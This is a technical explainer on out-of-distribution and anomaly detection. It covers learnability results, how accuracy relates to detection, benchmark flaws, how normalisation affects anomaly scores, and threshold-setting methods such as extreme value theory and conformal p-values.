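Li and colleagues illustrate this with known values that follow a normal distribution around 0 and unknown values that follow one around 2, both with variance 1. A density model with the correct mean of 0 rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, and its AUROC is 0.855. A model with a mean far below 0 fits the known data very poorly, but it gives larger values higher anomaly scores and reaches 0.921. It does better only because the unknown values happen to lie above 0. If they lay around −2, its AUROC would be 0.079.

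The same conflict appeared in real features. The researchers started with the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its fitted covariance matrix with one that ignores how the features vary. As they did so, the model's fit to ImageNet steadily worsened while its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Its loss worked fairly well for detecting iNaturalist images but failed badly on textures, which the generator could often rebuild accurately from noisy copies despite never having trained on them.

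### What broad training adds

Still, detectors often work. ReAct reaches an AUROC of 0.937 on far OOD images with a network trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes. A network needs far more features to distinguish a thousand classes than three, which makes it more likely that at least some of those features respond differently to an unknown object. The experiments with two or three classes show that the failure is possible, but they exaggerate how common it is in larger classifiers.

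Models with broader training do better still. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied versions of CLIP without training them further on the known data. On four benchmarks, models that classified the known images more accurately also detected unknown ones better. A straight line fitted to the two measures accounted for at least 92% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.92).

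Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes helps, and they recommend it to anyone who must use a classifier for detection. But their comparison of 54 models also gives a reason for caution, because some of the best had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the images in ImageNet-OOD, and so had already been trained on the supposedly unknown classes. Their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped, while their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

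Broad pretraining therefore supports the first step of the argument but weakens its practical conclusion. It helps because it supplies features that training on the known classes would never have rewarded. A developer who starts from a broadly pretrained model no longer relies on the known classes alone, and can expect good results mainly for unknowns that the pretraining covered.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also concludes that detection performance depends largely on the learned features. The study compared convolutional networks trained from scratch with a fine-tuned vision transformer. For both designs, scores based on class probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images from known classes. For unknown images that differed strongly from the known classes, scores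 based on feature geometry performed best on the convolutional networks, while a gradient-based score and a form of reconstruction error performed well on the transformer.

### When detection is provably learnable

Other researchers have studied whether any method could learn detection from known examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection learnable if a single procedure gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error as training examples accumulate. It must do so at a rate that holds for every pair of known and unknown sources under consideration. Unlike ordinary classification, detection can't meet this standard without some assumption about the data's source.

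One obstacle is that known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose known readings are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and unknown ones between 1 and 3. A reading of 1.5 could come from either source, and the best decision depends on how common unknowns are. If they make up 10% of readings, it is best to accept everything between 1 and 2, but if they make up 90%, it is best to reject it. The training data contains no unknowns, so a model cannot learn from it which case applies. Fang and colleagues prove that, whenever such overlap is possible, detection is unlearnable for any family of rules that includes one that accepts all the known inputs and one that rejects all the unknown ones.

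Even without overlap, they prove that detection is unlearnable under three conditions:

- The family of rules has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs it can label in every possible way. Common neural networks generally satisfy this.
- For every input, at least one rule in the family rejects it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.

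A finite VC dimension normally makes classification learnable, so this result shows how much is lost without examples from one side of the boundary. Any finite set of known readings leaves gaps, and a reading that falls in a gap could have come from either source.

Detection is learnable in some settings. If the known and unknown sources do not overlap, fully connected networks can learn it if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are far too many possible images for the guarantee to be useful in practice. A more relevant case is a developer with a fixed, finite list of known datasets. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each dataset, some rule in the family comes close to the best possible result both at accepting the known inputs and at rejecting every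 unknown source under consideration.

Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the unknowns clearly differ in both content and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so the difficulty affects the ranking of inputs as well as the choice of threshold.

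In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a less pessimistic result by relaxing the standard. They also consider methods that eventually succeed on every pair of sources, even if some pairs need many more examples than others.

| Assumption about the sources | Learnable if the number of examples may vary | Learnable with one fixed number of examples |
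|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance | Yes | Yes, if the known region has limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of one source changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the known region has limited size |
| No overlap, and the known region has no dents | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the known data has a density | Yes | No |

The first row disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues, since detection fails there even with no restriction on the rules. In the second row, if the gap is wider than a distance τ, a nearest-neighbour detector can accept every input within τ of a training example. This detector never accepts an unknown input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all the known ones.

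However, the gap must exist in the numbers the detector compares. Photographs of cats and dogs differ in many ways, but there was almost no gap between them in the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The theorems state what separation a detector needs, and the experiments of Li and colleagues show that a classifier's training can remove it.

### Do more accurate classifiers detect better?

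Several earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting unknowns. If this held in general, detection would improve as developers made classifiers more accurate. However, the studies compared networks of different designs and sizes, so a larger network could have improved both accuracy and detection without one causing the other.

Krumpl and colleagues removed this complication by using the same design, ResNet-50, and the same training collection, ImageNet, for all 56 of their models, so that only the training method differed. Average detection performance across 21 detectors and eight collections of unknown images improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level, −0.08 above it, and close to zero (0.04) over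 the whole range.

The rise comes mostly from one group of models that were trained to withstand deliberately altered images, a kind of training that lowers their accuracy. The fall is very small on average but varies a lot between detectors. It is pronounced for ReAct and for SCALE, a related method that rescales features, and negligible for GRAM. Many leading detectors did best, or nearly best, on the original ResNet-50, the model researchers usually use to develop them.

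Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, traced the cause of a much larger fall in AUROC for unknown images. Torchvision, a popular software library, offers two versions of ResNet-50. The second, trained with a newer method, is 4% more accurate than the first, but its AUROC is 12% lower. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch, adding one component of the newer method at a time.

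Label smoothing and mixup caused most of the decline in recognising unknown classes. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, and mixup trains it on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Both discourage very large logits, and they lower the largest logit more for known images than for unknown ones. For example, if a known image's top logit falls from 10 to 6 while an unknown image's falls from 8 to 6.4, the unknown image now looks more familiar than the known one.

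Other ingredients, such as erasing random patches of the image or training for longer, had little effect. Detection using nearest-neighbour distance changed by at most about one percentage point, because the damage was mainly in the logits. Xiong and colleagues could therefore undo much of the damage, while keeping accuracy high, by retraining only the last layer without label smoothing and mixup. Zhang and colleagues found that altering the training images generally helps detection, but these results show that alterations that also change the labels can harm it.

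These results are consistent with the strong correlation in CLIP models. Broader training can add features that help with both tasks, while label smoothing can raise accuracy without adding anything that distinguishes unknowns. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reported a negative correlation on large benchmarks, which Krumpl and colleagues explain as one part of the same rise and fall.

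In the study of 56 models, the pairing of model and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the model or the detector alone. Only the kind of unknown image accounted for more, at 34%. Krumpl and colleagues advise developers who use newer training methods to prefer detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or to test several detectors on their own model. The main study covers only one network design, although a smaller check with vision transformers gave similar results.

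### Saturated and mislabelled test sets

Both sides of this dispute rely on benchmarks that can mislead. Many methods now score so well on the most common ones that the results barely distinguish them. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine detectors based on CLIP and then built harder tests. One, ImageNet-X, splits closely related ImageNet classes into known and unknown, so dalmatians may be known and Great Pyrenees dogs unknown.

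| Unknown images | Lowest AUROC of the nine | Highest AUROC of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Common collections | 0.904 | 0.948 |
| Harder existing collections | 0.604 | 0.825 |
| ImageNet-X | 0.674 | 0.810 |
| Wildlife camera photographs | 0.576 | 0.787 |
| Satellite images | 0.514 | 0.564 |

The problem could look nearly solved from the first row alone and impossible from the last. The ranking of the methods also changes, and the best detector on the common collections came eighth of nine on ImageNet-X. None of these tests measures how often a deployed system will meet each kind of unknown.

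The wildlife photographs are another case where higher accuracy did not mean better detection. Training CLIP's text prompts on a few examples per class raised its accuracy on the known animals from 8% to 41% but lowered the AUROC from 0.764 to 0.714. On the satellite images, the same training raised both.

Mislabelled images also distort the results. *In or Out?* found that in some popular test collections more than half of the "unknown" images contained an object from a known class. If 20% of the "unknown" images were mislabelled in this way, a perfect detector with its threshold set to accept 95% of known images would also accept 95% of the mislabelled ones. Its FPR95 would be 19% and its AUROC only 0.90, even though it had made no mistakes on the images that were truly unknown. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one collection and 1,305 from another because of such overlap.

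Other flaws make detectors look better than they are. In the first version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues maintain, some classes used as training outliers also appeared among the test unknowns, so a detector trained on those outliers was doing ordinary classification. The newer version separates the two sets of classes.

Labelling errors may also affect the estimate of irreducible error. ImageNet-OOD excludes the known classes, but a photograph filed under an unknown class can still have a known object in the background. If this made 10% of the images in ImageNet-OOD indistinguishable from known ones, the oracle's AUROC could not exceed 0.95.

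## Normalisation: how rescaling hides or reveals an anomaly

Two detectors that use the same data and the same kind of score can flag different inputs if they rescale the data differently. Normalisation puts measurements on a common scale, and most methods do this by subtracting a typical value from each measurement and dividing by some measure of spread. An anomaly can go undetected if it distorts those two numbers, or if the rescaling removes whatever made it unusual.

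### Ten readings on three scales

Suppose a sensor reports 9, 10, 10, 11, 9, 10, 11, 10, 10 and 1000. There are three common ways to rescale a reading x:

- The z-score is (x − mean) / standard deviation.
- Min–max scaling is (x − smallest) / (largest − smallest), which puts every reading between 0 and 1.
- Median-based scaling is (x − median) / spread. The spread is usually the interquartile range (IQR), which is the width of the middle half of the sorted readings, or the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the readings' distances from their median.

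Here the mean is 109 and the standard deviation is 313. The median is 10, the IQR is 1 and the MAD is 0.5.

| Scaling | Readings from 9 to 11 | Reading of 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| z-score | −0.32 to −0.31 | 2.85 |
| Min–max | 0 to 0.002 | 1 |
| Median and IQR | −1 to 1 | 990 |
| Median and MAD | −2 to 2 | 1,980 |

A popular rule flags any reading with a z-score above three, meaning it is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The rule doesn't flag the 1000, and it wouldn't flag a reading of one million either, because the largest possible z-score depends only on the number of readings, and with this few it can't exceed three.

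If one of n readings lies a distance d above the mean, the others must lie a total of d below it. Their squared deviations are smallest when they share this total equally, and then add up to d²/(n − 1). The squared deviations of all the readings therefore add up to at least d² + d²/(n − 1), or d²n/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root shows that the standard deviation is at least d√n/(n − 1), so no z-score can exceed

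(n − 1)/√n.

The limit is 2.85 for ten readings and 3.02 for 11, so the rule can't flag anything in a sample of ten or fewer. (Some software divides by n instead of n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation. The limit for ten readings is then exactly 3, which is still not more than 3.)

The z-score fails here because the mean and standard deviation include the reading of 1000. The nine earlier readings alone have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which would give the 1000 a z-score of about 1,400. Calculating the mean and standard deviation from clean past data avoids the problem, but many users have no data they know to be clean.

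One anomaly can also hide another, an effect called masking. If the sensor also records a reading of 50, the mean becomes 104 and the standard deviation 298. The 50 then has a z-score of −0.18, which is closer to zero than an ordinary reading of 10, at −0.31. With the median and MAD, the 50 has a score of 40 and the 1000 has a score of 990.

Median-based scaling becomes unreliable with the IQR once more than a quarter of the readings are extreme in the same direction, and with the MAD once about half are. Both measures are zero for a rain gauge that reports zero on most days, so the readings can't be divided by either one.

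### Rescaling several features

When a detector compares inputs on several features, the scaling also determines how much each feature counts. Suppose a bank compares payments by amount and time of day. Payment A differs from its nearest neighbour by 300 euros, and payment B differs from its nearest neighbour by two hours. One very large payment has stretched the range of amounts to 10,000 euros, but the middle half of the amounts spans only 50 euros. The middle half of the times spans eight hours.

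Min–max scaling turns the two differences into 300/10,000 = 0.03 for A and 2/24 = 0.08 for B, so B looks more isolated. Dividing by the IQR gives 6 for A and 0.25 for B, which reverses the order.

Kandanaarachchi, Muñoz and colleagues (2019), in *On normalization and algorithm selection for unsupervised outlier detection*, prove that rescaling can leave an ordinary point farther from its neighbours than an outlier is from its own. They also placed 100 points at random and rescaled them using z-scores, min–max, the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation. With two features, the choice of scaling changed the nearest neighbour of about 5% of the points. With 20 features, it changed the nearest neighbour of 25%, and adding one outlier raised this to 30%.

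Isolation forest is less sensitive to how features are rescaled. It makes each random cut within a feature's range, so stretching or shifting the feature makes no difference. But changes to the relative gaps between values can still affect the result. For example, a logarithmic scale spaces 1, 10 and 100 evenly, while on an ordinary scale 100 is much farther from 10 than 1 is.

*A Novel Data Pre-processing Technique* (2021) re-expressed eight datasets in such ways and then applied min–max scaling. The AUROC of both isolation forest and local outlier factor changed with the form of the data. Replacing each value with its rank gave consistent results, because the re-expressions preserve order. But ranks discard distance, so the last reading in the sensor example would get the same rank whether it was 12 or 1000.

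Researchers have not settled on one normalisation method. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) used the median and IQR because anomalies distort them less than the mean and standard deviation. *ODIM* (2023), which introduces a detector based on a partly trained generative model, found min–max scaling better than z-scores on most of its tabular datasets. The paper does not claim that min–max is the best choice, even for its own detector.

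### Scaling each window separately

Detectors for time series usually cut a long recording into short stretches called windows. A developer can compute the mean and standard deviation once for the whole dataset or separately for each window.

A window with the values 10, 11, 10, 11 has a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation (dividing by n) of 0.5, so its z-scores are −1, 1, −1, 1. A window with the values 100, 110, 100, 110 has a mean of 105 and a standard deviation of 5, so its z-scores are the same. Min–max scaling also makes the windows identical, turning both into 0, 1, 0, 1. Both methods remove the tenfold difference in level. If a series jumps from the first pattern to the second, a detector that receives only the scaled values could detect the jump in a window that spans it, but every later window looks normal again.

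By contrast, rescaling magnifies tiny fluctuations. The nearly flat window 10.00, 10.01, 10.00, 10.01 also becomes −1, 1, −1, 1, so sensor noise looks like a strong pattern. In *NP-Free*, Lee, Lin and Stolz (2023) describe the same two problems when z-scores rescale an entire series. In one public dataset, they found a series that looked plainly different from two others until scaling made all three look alike.

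Per-window scaling can also reveal anomalies that a single scale for the whole dataset would hide. Suppose a website gets about 1,000 requests a minute during the day and about 10 a minute at night. A burst of 60 requests at 3 a.m. is tiny compared with the daily swing, but it stands out within its own window. The limit on z-scores still applies, so no value in a window of 32 readings can score above about 5.5.

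Scaling each window by its own mean and standard deviation is popular largely because it works very well in forecasting. In *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues (2025) tested four forecasting models on datasets absent from their training. The method cut the average error by 89% compared with raw data, from 9.38 to 1.02 on a measure that adjusts for differences in scale.

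A forecasting model that scales each window can restore the original level after making its prediction, by multiplying by the window's standard deviation and adding its mean. A detector that scores only the scaled window loses that information, unless developers give it each window's mean and standard deviation as extra features.

### What clipping and gap filling erase

Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit. If a system clips sensor readings at 20, then 25, 1000 and one million all become 20. The detector may still flag the result, but it can't distinguish a slightly high reading from a broken sensor. If the limit is 11, and 11 is within the normal range, the 1000 becomes an ordinary reading. Clipping can also help, and ReAct improves detection in some networks by capping their features.

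Some systems discard values that are extreme after rescaling. When a window is almost flat, its standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it can make the values that follow enormous. Ahmed and colleagues therefore discarded scaled values above 10 or below -10 when training some of their models. After the window 10, 11, 10, 11, this rule removes anything below 5.5 or above 15.5. This keeps a few huge numbers from dominating the training, but it also means the model never learns from a sudden jump to 100.

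Filling a gap with an estimate removes the evidence that anything was missing. If a sensor fails during a storm and the system draws a straight line between the readings on either side, the record shows calm conditions for a period when nothing was measured. The estimates also affect later scores. Readings of 9, 11, 9 and 11 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so a new reading of 12 has a z-score of 2. If the system adds four estimated values of 10, the standard deviation falls to 0.71 and the z-score rises to 2.83, which makes a fairly ordinary reading look suspicious. Marking estimated values and leaving them out of the statistics prevents both errors.

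Removing duplicates can cause a similar loss. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* removed them because many detectors cannot handle repeated points. In network traffic, though, a flood of identical requests may be the attack itself.

### Conflicting results on time series

Two evaluations from 2025 appear to disagree about whether normalisation helps. In *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, Hamon, Lemaire and colleagues (2025) compared no scaling with min–max, z-scores, and median and IQR scaling. They tested two detectors, isolation forest and local outlier factor, on 94 time series, including heart recordings and computer performance data. They ran each detector both on the raw values in each window and on ten summary features computed from those values, using four window lengths.

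Unscaled data had the best average rank in 11 of the 16 comparisons and tied for best in another. Z-scores came last in six of the eight comparisons on raw values. The ranks do not show how large the differences in performance were, and some average ranks were very close. On the heart recordings with windows of 64 values, the average rank was 2.21 without scaling and 2.23 with min–max scaling.

*A Multi-Step Comparative Framework for Anomaly Detection in IoT Data Streams* (Al-Qudah and AlMahamid, 2025) tests how well three models detect attacks in the network traffic of household devices: an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), an autoencoder, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The table gives the share of records each model labelled correctly without the paper's optional extra steps.

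| Model | No scaling | Min–max | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.48% | 97.84% | 99.52% |
| Autoencoder | 93.29% | 93.45% | 94.08% |
| Gradient boosting | 99.84% | 99.84% | 99.84% |

About 94.3% of the test records were attacks, so a program that labelled everything an attack would almost exactly match the unscaled LSTM's accuracy and beat the autoencoder's in every column. The LSTM did improve with scaling, though. The published rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 80% of normal traffic without scaling and about 7% with z-scores. They also suggest a test set of only about 1,250 records, some 70 of them normal, so the 7% figure is based on about five mistakes.

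The disagreement most likely arises because the two teams scaled different things. Hamon and colleagues scaled the values within each window, which removes differences in level between windows. Al-Qudah and AlMahamid scaled each of 31 features with statistics from the whole training set, which preserves those differences and stops features with values above 50,000 from dominating the rest.

A further test by Hamon and colleagues supports this explanation. Local outlier factor improved on most of their datasets when they scaled each summary feature across all the windows, instead of scaling the values inside each window. It got worse on the heart recordings, so the kind of scaling does not fully explain the results.

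The effect of rescaling also depends on the detector. Neural networks often train poorly on very large inputs, while decision trees depend mainly on the order of the values, which explains why gradient boosting gained nothing from rescaling. Al-Qudah and AlMahamid also trained the LSTM and gradient boosting on labelled attacks, so those two models could learn which differences mattered, whereas Hamon and colleagues used no labels in training. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown.

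In *Unveiling the Flaws*, Koran, Hojjati and Armanfard (2024) trained a detector called USAD on data from a water treatment plant 25 times, each from a different random starting point. Normalisation greatly raised its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, but it also made the results vary more from run to run. They warn that researchers can make a new method look better than it is by picking a favourable scaling or starting point.

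Some systems also rescale their anomaly scores before applying a threshold. Suppose one sensor's prediction error has a median of 1 and an interquartile range (IQR) of 0.1, while another's has a median of 50 and an IQR of 20. If today's errors are 3 and 60, the second is larger, but subtracting the median and dividing by the IQR gives 20 for the first and 0.5 for the second. *Position* (2024), a critique of research on time-series detectors, found that scaling scores this way improved results on WADI, a noisy dataset from a water distribution system.

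### Why short feature vectors pass unnoticed

The same issues arise inside neural networks. Plain black or single-colour images contain little variation, so they tend to activate a network weakly and produce short feature vectors. Müller and Hein found that detectors using Mahalanobis distance often classify such vectors as familiar.

An unfamiliar input can look familiar if its feature vector is short. Suppose a class has mean features (4, 0), with variances of 16 and 4, and the features vary independently. A threshold of 6 on the squared Mahalanobis distance accepts about 95% of the class if its features are Gaussian. An unfamiliar input at (0, 8) has a squared distance of 16/16 + 64/4 = 17, so the detector flags it. An input at (0, 2) points in the same direction but has a squared distance of 16/16 + 4/4 = 2, so it passes. Even (0, 0) passes, with a squared distance of 1, because the first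 feature varies so much within the class that zero is only one standard deviation from its mean.

Müller and Hein saw this happen in SwinV2, the vision transformer whose features fit the Gaussian assumption badly. They rescaled the feature vectors of unfamiliar images but not those of ImageNet images. The detector caught every unfamiliar image when they doubled the vectors' length, and missed every one when they halved it or even replaced the vectors with zeros.

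Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances. Every vector then has length 1, so (0, 8) and (0, 2) both become (0, 1) and get the same score. The table gives the average FPR95 over five collections of unfamiliar images, and the FPR95 for one of them, NINCO.

| Model | Five collections, original length | Five collections, unit length | NINCO, original length | NINCO, unit length |
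|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| SwinV2 | 41.6% | 26.7% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 98.3% | 59.6% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5% | 52.0% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| ViT | 25.7% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT, different fine-tuning | 54.2% | 38.2% | 69.8% | 45.9% |

Rescaling to unit length improved the average across the five collections for 41 of the 44 models, and for 30 of them Mahalanobis++ was the best method tested. Rescaling also fixed the failures on simple synthetic images, both in SwinV2 and in a vision transformer based on CLIP. The CLIP model had failed on 14 of the 17 kinds of image and now failed on none.

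Part of the gain comes from a better fit to the Gaussian assumptions. In SwinV2, the deviation of individual classes' spread from the shared estimate fell from 0.26 to 0.12. False alarms also became less concentrated in certain classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the rejected images came from 634 of the thousand classes before scaling and 728 after.

The last two rows of the table show how much the effect of scaling depends on training. Both models have the same design and started from the same pretrained network, but they were fine-tuned with different learning rates and image alterations. The first model's feature vectors vary little in length, so scaling had nothing to correct. The second model labels ImageNet images slightly more accurately, but its vectors vary widely in length and it gains 16 percentage points from scaling.

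### When length carries the signal

Scaling vectors to unit length also discards any information in their length. If familiar vectors lie near (4, 0), an input at (40, 0) is an obvious anomaly, but scaling moves them all to or near (1, 0).

Results for the ordinary ResNet-50 suggest that this loss matters in practice. Rescaling to unit length lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD images. With the larger ResNet-101, FPR95 fell from 73.1% to 58.7% on near-OOD images and rose from 27.7% to 33.4% on far-OOD images. In these networks, length apparently helps to detect images that look very different from the training data but obscures subtler differences.

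Some earlier detectors use the length of the feature vector as the score, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce shorter vectors. Müller and Hein found that this often fails for networks with ordinary training. The unfamiliar photographs in NINCO tended to have longer vectors than ImageNet images, while synthetic noise tended to have shorter ones, so a rule that flags only short vectors or only long ones would miss many unfamiliar inputs. Other researchers train the network on unit-length features and use the original length as the score, which requires control over the training.

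Janiak and colleagues offer a compromise. They divide each vector by its length raised to a power β, which can keep part of the difference in length. With β at 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 16 shrink to 2 and 4, so the longer one is twice as long as the other instead of four times. A negative β exaggerates the difference, so with β at −0.5 the lengths become 8 and 64.

Rescaling to unit length raised the average FPR95 of two of their vision transformers from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%. Their rule for choosing β kept the averages at 35.8% and 25.3%. On a CLIP model, unit length lowered FPR95 from 33.5% to 27.8%, and the rule lowered it further, to 26.4%.

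## Thresholds: where the line is drawn and what it costs

Rescaling changes which inputs look most unfamiliar, but a detector still needs a threshold before it can act. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses. The opening section used invented scores for 20 cats and dogs and five other things. With those scores, a threshold of 0.85 causes no false alarms but misses the wolf and the fox, while a threshold of 0.25 misses nothing but flags three cats and dogs. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the higher threshold is better, with two errors against three. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the lower threshold is better, because the two misses are as bad as 20 false alarms and the lower threshold causes only three.

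If we knew the probability that an input is anomalous, the cheapest policy would be to flag it whenever that probability exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

A bank that loses 5 euros on a false alarm and 495 euros on a missed fraud should flag any payment with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. Developers rarely know these costs and probabilities, so they often use a conventional threshold without weighing the trade-off.

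AUROC measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the average share of anomalies caught as the false-alarm rate runs from 0% to 100%, so half of the range it averages over would flag more than half of all normal inputs. A detector that catches no anomalies until the false-alarm rate reaches 5%, and all of them from there on, has an AUROC of 0.95 but is useless to anyone who can tolerate a rate of only 1%.

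### Fixing a share of the data

The simplest method is to score a set of normal examples and put the threshold at a chosen percentile of their scores. The 95% convention behind FPR95 fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. *FourStat* (2026), which introduces a time-series detector, points out that such a threshold needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The normal examples must represent future ones. They should also be separate from the training data, because a model that has fitted that data closely may give it unusually low scores, which would make the threshold too low.

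Setting the threshold at a percentile of the normal scores does not control the miss rate, which is why ODIN's misses varied so widely between collections at a single threshold. Accepting 95% of normal inputs is a useful standard for comparing papers, but it is not an estimate of how many false alarms a user can tolerate. With a million normal inputs a day, it produces 50,000 false alarms.

In common software libraries, users instead specify the share of anomalies in the data, called contamination. *IsolationForest* in scikit-learn sets its threshold so that this share of the training data counts as anomalous. The default in PyOD, another library, is 10%, according to its manual, *Tabular Detectors*. If 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, that setting flags 1,000 payments, of which at least 990 are normal. If 2,000 are fraudulent, it misses at least 1,000 of them.

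Until version 0.22, scikit-learn's default also set the share of anomalies at 10%. The default now flags any input that scores above 0.5 on the isolation forest's scale, which an ordinary input can easily do when the data has no clear anomalies. PyThresh, a library that works with PyOD, collects methods that set a threshold from the scores, so users don't have to guess the share of anomalies beforehand.

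### Extreme value theory

A user who can tolerate only one false alarm per 100,000 inputs can't set the threshold directly from 10,000 past scores, because a sample that size would contain, on average, only 0.1 scores above the threshold. Extreme value theory estimates the threshold by extrapolating from the highest scores. After the North Sea flood of 1953, the Dutch used the theory to work out how high their dikes should be.

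Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, apply a version called peaks-over-threshold:

1. Take n past scores and choose a preliminary level t, usually their 98th percentile.
2. Keep the N_t scores above t and record how far each one exceeds it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. Its parameter σ sets their scale, and γ sets how slowly large values die out. If γ is negative, there is a maximum possible score. If it is positive, very high scores are relatively common.
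4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm probability q and compute the threshold

z_q ≈ t + (σ/γ) × [(q·n/N_t)^(−γ) − 1].

Suppose 200 of 10,000 scores exceed t = 5, and the fit gives σ = 1 and γ = 0.1. For q = 0.00001, the term q·n/N_t is 0.0005, and the threshold is 5 + 10 × (2.14 − 1) = 16.4. The threshold is sensitive to γ and would be 12.6 if γ were close to 0, or 22.9 if γ were 0.2. With only 200 excesses, an estimate of γ has a standard error of about 0.08, so an error of 0.1 is quite possible.

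The method assumes that t is high enough for the excesses to follow the Pareto form, which a theorem guarantees only as t approaches the top of the distribution. According to *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021), a high t leaves few excesses to fit, while a low t lets in ordinary scores that distort the fit. There is also little evidence for very small values of q. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle reach rates too low for a percentile, but tests it only at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

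Siffer and colleagues tested their streaming version on captured internet traffic. They scored each 50-millisecond window by the share of connection requests in it and set q to 0.0001. When they flagged all the traffic in the windows that raised an alarm, they caught 86% of the attack traffic and wrongly flagged less than 4% of the rest. The 4% can't be compared directly with q, because it counts individual traffic records and q applies to whole windows.

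### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that offers a guarantee in place of an extrapolation. The developer sets aside n normal examples, called the calibration set, that played no part in training. For a new input x, the p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples that score at least S(x)) / (n + 1),

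and the detector flags x if p(x) is at or below a chosen level α. If x is normal, then

P[p(x) ≤ α] ≤ α.

The guarantee on false alarms holds for any score, good or bad. A normal input's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration scores, so its chance of ranking in the top 1% is at most 1%. With a useless score, the false alarm rate is still at most 1%, but the system catches hardly any anomalies.

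An input that scores higher than all n calibration examples gets a p-value of 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible. With 99 examples that is 0.01, so an airplane and a slightly odd cat both get 0.01 if both outscore all 99. A developer who sets α to 0.001 needs at least 999 calibration examples, because with only 99 the detector will never flag anything.

The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 99 points and α = 0.01, the average is 1%, but a formula that Bates and colleagues cite implies that about 14% of calibration sets give a true rate above 2%. They note that a rate above 1.5% remains quite possible even with 1,600 points. They therefore propose adjusted p-values, whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment raises the p-values, so the detector catches fewer anomalies. With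 1,000 calibration points, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

### When the normal data shifts

All four methods assume that future normal scores will follow the same distribution as the ones that set the threshold. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve, and then a dirty camera lens raises all of them by one standard deviation. A threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5% now has a rate of 26%. One set for 0.1% has a rate of 1.8%, and one set for 0.001% has a rate of 0.055%. These rates are about 5, 18 and 55 times the planned ones, so the proportional increase is largest for the strictest thresholds. If a shift lowers the scores of all inputs, false alarms become rarer and misses more common.

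A fixed contamination setting, the share of data a detector is set to flag, can hide a rise in anomalies. If a system refits its detector every day with the share set to 10%, it flags a tenth of the data both on a quiet day and on a day when attacks make up 30% of the traffic, so the alarm rate doesn't show that anything has changed.

A shift in the data breaks the ranking argument behind conformal p-values. *ConfHit* (2026) states the condition for this argument as exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration examples and the new input carries no information. Once normal inputs tend to score higher than the calibration examples, the guarantee no longer applies. Researchers have extended the method to covariate shift by weighting the calibration examples, but the developer must then know or estimate how the mix of inputs has changed.

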